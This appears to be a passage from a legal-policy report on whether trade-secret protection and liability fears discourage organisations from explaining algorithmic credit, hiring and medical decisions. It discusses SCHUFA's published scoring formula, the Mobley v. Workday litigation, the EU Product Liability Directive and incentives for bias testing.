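Someone who finds another person's recently settled debt in her file can see that it lowers her score by 164 points, and that after two years it would still lower it by 112. Rodríguez lacked this kind of information when he tried to convince the parole board that one wrong answer mattered. She can also get it before she is refused, which answers much of Hubrig's objection for this score.

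SCHUFA's published points do not show that 100 is the right number for a settled debt, or that somebody who paid two years ago is a better risk than somebody who paid last month. They explain a refusal only if the company used the new score. Customers of companies that still use the older industry scores may have to rely on the October judgments.

SCHUFA's decision to publish a formula suggests that a credit bureau can stay in business without hiding its weights. It doesn't show that the secrecy SCHUFA won in 2014 was unnecessary, because SCHUFA designed this formula for publication and hasn't published the old ones. It is also too early to see the effect on its business, since the €304 million in revenue reported by SCHUFA (2026) is for 2025, the last full year before the new score. A comparison of how well the old and new scores predict default would be more informative, since it would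 show whether the simpler, public formula predicts less accurately.

### Showing the secret to a few people

Courts and authorities can let a limited group examine a model without publishing it. Who is in the group affects which mistakes it is likely to find.

| Arrangement | Who sees the protected material | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hearing | The judge, the lawyers and someone from each side | The affected person can compare it with what she knows | She can't warn others about a fault |
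| Protective order | Usually her lawyers and experts | People on her side look for faults | She has to pay them and may not see it herself |
| Independent inspection | An authority or court-appointed expert | It costs her little and reveals the secret to few people | Nobody on her side examines the system |

The EU's trade secrets directive offers a model for closed hearings. A judge can restrict who attends and who reads the documents, and publish a version of the judgment without the confidential passages. At least one person from each side must have access, along with their lawyers. These rules were written for disputes about stolen trade secrets and don't automatically cover a rejected loan applicant's claim for an explanation. But since April 2025, German civil courts have been able to use similar protections in other cases.

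Being in the room would help the applicant with the namesake, because an expert could check the calculation but only she would recognise that the missed payment wasn't hers. An expert is more useful than the affected person for finding a fault in the code, such as the one Adams found in the DNA program.

Adams's work also shows a drawback of confidentiality, because the protective order kept the details of his findings from other defendants whose cases involved the same program. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked the judge to lift the order, and she did. If a fault affects everyone a system scores, a court could require the company to disclose the fault but let it keep the rest of the code confidential.

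An inspection by a data protection authority is the most realistic option for someone in CK's position. The GDPR lets the authority demand all the information it needs and binds its staff to secrecy, so she wouldn't have to hire an expert over a contract worth 240 euros. But an inspection doesn't guarantee her a useful explanation. Blasek notes that SCHUFA's scoring was already subject to independent expert review and disclosure to the supervisory authority. The claimant in the October case still received a table in which his chance of paying the same bank ranged from 2% to 22%, with no explanation of the difference.

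All these arrangements depend on the organisation giving somebody access. The Dutch government wouldn't show SyRI's model even to the judges, and it lost because it had to justify the system and couldn't do so while keeping the model secret. When the affected person has to prove the fault instead, an organisation could win by refusing access, unless the court responds to the refusal by presuming in that person's favour.

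## Does fear of liability keep organisations from explaining?

A company with no secret to protect may still prefer not to explain its decisions. A refused applicant can show a court anything the company tells her about its system. If the company studies the system for itself, a court may later order it to hand over what it found.

### How an explanation becomes evidence

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a firm that explains credit models with Shapley values. A lender's support staff could use its explanations to tell a customer something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". American credit law forbids scoring systems from marking down applicants aged 62 or over for their age, so a 64-year-old who was refused credit and given that explanation would have good grounds to start a lawsuit.

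An internal test can be more damaging because it covers everybody and shows what the organisation knew. Under the federal law on age discrimination at work, a court can double an award of lost pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. If an employer's test shows that its hiring software rejects older people, and the employer keeps using the software, the test result is evidence for doubling the award.

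Even correcting a fault can be legally risky. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. Some of the successful candidates sued, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination before it could discard them. An employer that changes its software before the next group applies is safer, because nobody in that group has earned a result under the old rule.

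Suppose the invented lender thinks there is a 20% chance that awarding points for years at an address is unlawful discrimination. Testing the rule costs €50,000, and replacing it would cost another €200,000. If the rule is unlawful and the lender never tests it, refused immigrants have a 10% chance of proving their case and winning €5 million. If the lender tests and replaces the unlawful rule, the damages fall to €2 million because fewer people are harmed, but the test results raise the lender's chance of losing to 40%.

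Expected cost = cost of testing + chance of a fault × (cost of fixing it + chance of losing × damages)

Not testing: 0.2 × (0.1 × €5 million) = €100,000

Testing and fixing: €50,000 + 0.2 × (€200,000 + 0.4 × €2 million) = €250,000

On these figures, the lender saves €150,000 by not testing. This saving depends heavily on how likely the immigrants are to win without the test. If their chance were 30% instead of 10%, not testing would cost the lender €300,000, and testing would be cheaper.

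Explaining can also reduce liability. American lenders must give reasons for a refusal, so a lender that says nothing is breaking the law. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have treated an employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case, so good testing helps an employer defend itself.

People may also be less likely to sue if they get an honest answer. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, and the hospitals offered money as well as explanations, so the figures don't show the effect of explanations alone. But they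 suggest that organisations can admit mistakes without a large increase in lawsuits.

### What organisations say about it

Bhatt and colleagues listed eight uses of explanations, based on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Five were for engineers, who mostly wanted to find faults in their models, three were for staff such as loan officers and content moderators, and none was for the people affected by the decisions.

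The interviewees gave mostly technical reasons for this. Explanations often reflected chance patterns in the data, so experts had to check them first, and some took too long to compute. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method kept picking the same few unusual drivers for everyone. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because explanations can reveal information about the model or the people in its training data.

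Bhatt and colleagues do not report fear of being sued as a reason for not explaining. They instead describe legal reasons to explain. Financial firms needed explanations for internal reviews by their risk and legal teams, and another company wanted them to answer customers' complaints.

This doesn't rule out fear of liability as a reason. About half of the people interviewed at organisations already using explanations were researchers or engineers, who may not know why a legal department turned down a proposal. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more open than average. The interviews are also about seven years old.

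Newer research also finds difficulties other than the law. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), practitioners found it hard to judge whether an explanation was any good. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers designed explanations for people who would use a medical model. The researchers, who did not ask users, judged that 88% of the solutions would probably make no sense to anyone without machine-learning expertise. Some developers presented lists of pixel values or unlabelled SHAP charts, which would clearly baffle most patients. Developers in an experiment have little reason to fear a lawsuit, so a company that stopped fearing liability could still explain its decisions badly.

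The way organisations handle unwelcome results is better evidence of legal caution. In New York, auditors said some employers had paid for a bias audit and then decided not to post it. A lawsuit against the software company Workday shows how far a company can go to keep such tests private.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

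Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains how the federal court in San Francisco has responded. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. A company that makes a spreadsheet isn't responsible if an employer uses it to remove everybody over 40, but Workday's position was different because, according to the applicants, its software itself rejected some people and recommended others. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the court also let claims under Californian law go ahead.

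The applicants wanted to see Workday's own tests for bias. According to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a discovery order from the District Court, N.D. California, they first asked for the group membership data Workday had used to look for demographic disparities. Workday replied that no such data existed. The applicants also asked for internal audit documents, which Workday said were protected by attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential.

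On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge agreed that Workday's bias-testing data was privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, give the reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but the judge held that this did not oblige it to disclose the data. A company can therefore use its bias tests to reassure customers while withholding the results from people who say they suffered from bias.

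Maatman and colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to put lawyers in charge of such tests so that the results stay privileged. This makes testing safer for the company, which may correct a fault it learns of in private. But it discourages openness, because a company that shares the results with a regulator, or uses them to improve its business, has a weaker claim to withhold them from a court.

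The privilege doesn't cover everything. The magistrate judge ordered Workday to produce workforce reports and documents on its compliance with federal equal-opportunity rules. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these documents could show whether it knew about possible disparities.

The applicants have had less success getting data about themselves. The court found that the employers, not Workday, control the data on their applicants, and in July 2026 it rejected the argument that Workday possesses the data because it is stored on Workday's servers. Some of the employers had told the applicants' lawyers to ask Workday for the data.

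In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It also says the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained doesn't include it.

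These arguments show how a lack of explanations can protect a company, whether or not anybody planned it. If employers had told each applicant whether the software scored them, the applicants could now prove that they belong in the case. Workday also has an argument that doesn't depend on missing information. It says applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. That may suggest the features made little difference, but most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply, so only a comparison of success rates could settle it. The court will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

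### Europe's new rules on defective products

An American court can order a company to disclose evidence, but the applicants must still prove their case with whatever they get. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier to win against a company that discloses too little. It covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and it treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

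Suppose an AI system misses pneumonia on an X-ray and the patient becomes seriously ill. She has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a doctor's reading of the X-ray, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate.

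The court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. According to the preamble to the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. This comes close to ordering an explanation. The court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential, but it must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence.

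If the system is very complex, the patient may still find it excessively difficult to prove her case after disclosure. She then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury, and the court must presume the rest. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, which will be easier if it can explain what its system did.

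The directive also gives companies less reason to avoid learning about defects in their systems. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the court judges this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the manufacturer knew. A company that never tested its system therefore can't use its ignorance as a defence.

But these rules wouldn't compensate a borrower merely for being refused a loan. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. If the refusal caused diagnosed depression, the borrower might try to claim, but would have to show that the scoring software was less safe than people are entitled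 to expect.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped her. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which could include discrimination in recruitment. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

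Older discrimination law partly fills the gap. In 1989 the European Court of Justice ruled on the Danish company Danfoss, whose employees couldn't tell how it calculated their pay supplements. The Court held that if women showed they earned less than men on average, an employer with such an opaque system had to prove that it wasn't discriminating. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to give her any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

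The same reasoning could apply to a scoring system that nobody will explain. But under the Danfoss ruling, the women needed average pay figures for a fairly large number of employees. Someone who has been refused a loan rarely has comparable figures for other applicants.

### When an overseer has seen the explanation

If a radiologist sees a heatmap and accepts the AI's wrong reading, the manufacturer may say that the radiologist should have caught the mistake. Under the Product Liability Directive, another person's error doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. National law determines whether the manufacturer can recover some of the money from the hospital and whether the patient can also sue the hospital for negligence.

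The manufacturer could still argue that the heatmap made its product safe enough, since a court must consider how a company presents a product and what instructions it gives. But the court must also consider the product's foreseeable use. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heatmaps overruled only about half of the AI's wrong readings, which contradicts any expectation by the manufacturer that doctors will catch every mistake.

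American law gives manufacturers a different reason to explain. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. But the exemption also leaves more of the responsibility with the doctor. Lima and colleagues warned of this kind of shift, in which staff could take the blame for a designer's faults.

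In lending, showing an explanation to the employee who oversees a decision can increase the employer's liability. Suppose a clerk sees that the formula penalises women and confirms a refusal anyway. The applicant would normally sue the lender, and courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to their employer. The lender therefore has a legal reason to keep such explanations from its clerks. If the clerks resemble the participants in Chan's experiment, some of them would also rather not see the explanations.

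An employer can't safely blame the software either. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In Mobley's case, the court has treated screening by an employer's chosen criteria as the employer's own act. Strydom points out that employers can't count on a vendor's privileged tests to defend their decisions, so they will need their own evidence to show that their screening is fair.

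### Would immunity make companies more open?

The United States has already tried removing liability from companies that feared the legal consequences of reviewing what their users posted. In 1991 a court held that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for defamatory material it had not reviewed. In 1995 another court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable, partly because it moderated its message boards. Together, the rulings made it legally safer for companies not to review posts.

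Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, even if they moderate it. Websites no longer risked liability by checking users' posts, but the law also ended many lawsuits before a court could order a platform to disclose anything. In Stewart's collection, the only challengers who lost despite full access to the evidence were challenging online platforms.

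Section 230 makes it safer for a platform to explain why its algorithm hid a post, but doesn't require an explanation. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give users reasons for removing or restricting their posts.

Lenders and hiring software companies would struggle to use Section 230 as a defence, because it covers information that someone else provides and a score is the company's own work. In 2008 a federal appeals court denied the housing website Roommates.com immunity for questions it had written itself, which required users to state their sex and sexual orientation.

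### Changing the incentive

A narrower kind of protection lets a company test its system without having to give its opponents the results. American credit law has included such a protection since the 1990s. A lender can keep the results of a self-test confidential if it takes corrective action when the test shows it has probably broken the law. It loses the protection if it publishes the results or uses them to defend itself.

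This privilege is better for the public than the one Workday relied on, because a lender has to correct the fault to keep it. But it covers only tests that create new information, for example by sending people who pose as borrowers. It wouldn't apply if the hypothetical lender checked its scoring formula in the most obvious way, by calculating approval rates for immigrants from its own loan files.

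Another remedy is for courts to presume discrimination if the lender has never tested its formula. Suppose this raises the lender's chance of losing from 10% to 50% if the rule is unlawful. Suppose also that protecting the test results would return the chance of losing after a test from 40% to 10%. The lender's expected costs would be:

| Rule | Not testing | Testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants can use the test results | €100,000 | €250,000 |
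| The test results are confidential | €100,000 | €130,000 |
| Courts presume discrimination if there was no test | €500,000 | €250,000 |
| Confidential results and the presumption | €500,000 | €130,000 |

Confidentiality alone isn't enough to persuade this lender to test, because it still has to pay for the test and any correction. The presumption is enough, even if applicants can use the results. Adding confidentiality then saves the lender money but makes it harder for people it has already refused to get compensation. With other figures, confidentiality alone might be enough, particularly if testing is cheap and the lender mainly fears the evidence a test could produce.

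A presumption can also be unfair to a lender that did nothing wrong but can't prove it, so the lender needs a real chance to rebut it. But if courts accepted any plausible explanation as a rebuttal, a lender could run SHAP, choose a comparison group that made its formula look neutral and present the result. A test of how the formula treats different groups would be more convincing.

Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, combined some of these ideas. A company that found and corrected a violation through its own testing or review could use that as a defence, provided it also followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. This defence rewards companies for correcting faults without necessarily letting them keep the evidence secret.

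Legislators can also require companies to keep records, whether or not the companies want to examine their own systems. The most useful records would show which version of a system scored each person, what data it used, what score it gave and what the human reviewer did next. Such records could have shown which of the 15,000 people in Mobley's case the software scored. Companies also have less to fear from creating them than from running a bias test, because a list of scores doesn't directly show that anyone broke the law.

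The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. That is short for a legal dispute, since the group claims against Workday cover six years of applications. California's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. If a manufacturer leaves out a logging function that the law requires, a court will presume under the Product Liability Directive that the product is defective.

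Records can reveal discrimination only if somebody can link them to the groups that may have been treated worse. The data that Mobley's lawyers obtained doesn't contain the applicants' ages, so even a complete list of scores wouldn't show whether the software treated older people worse. A rule on records would also have to cover how organisations may collect such information and who may use it for testing.
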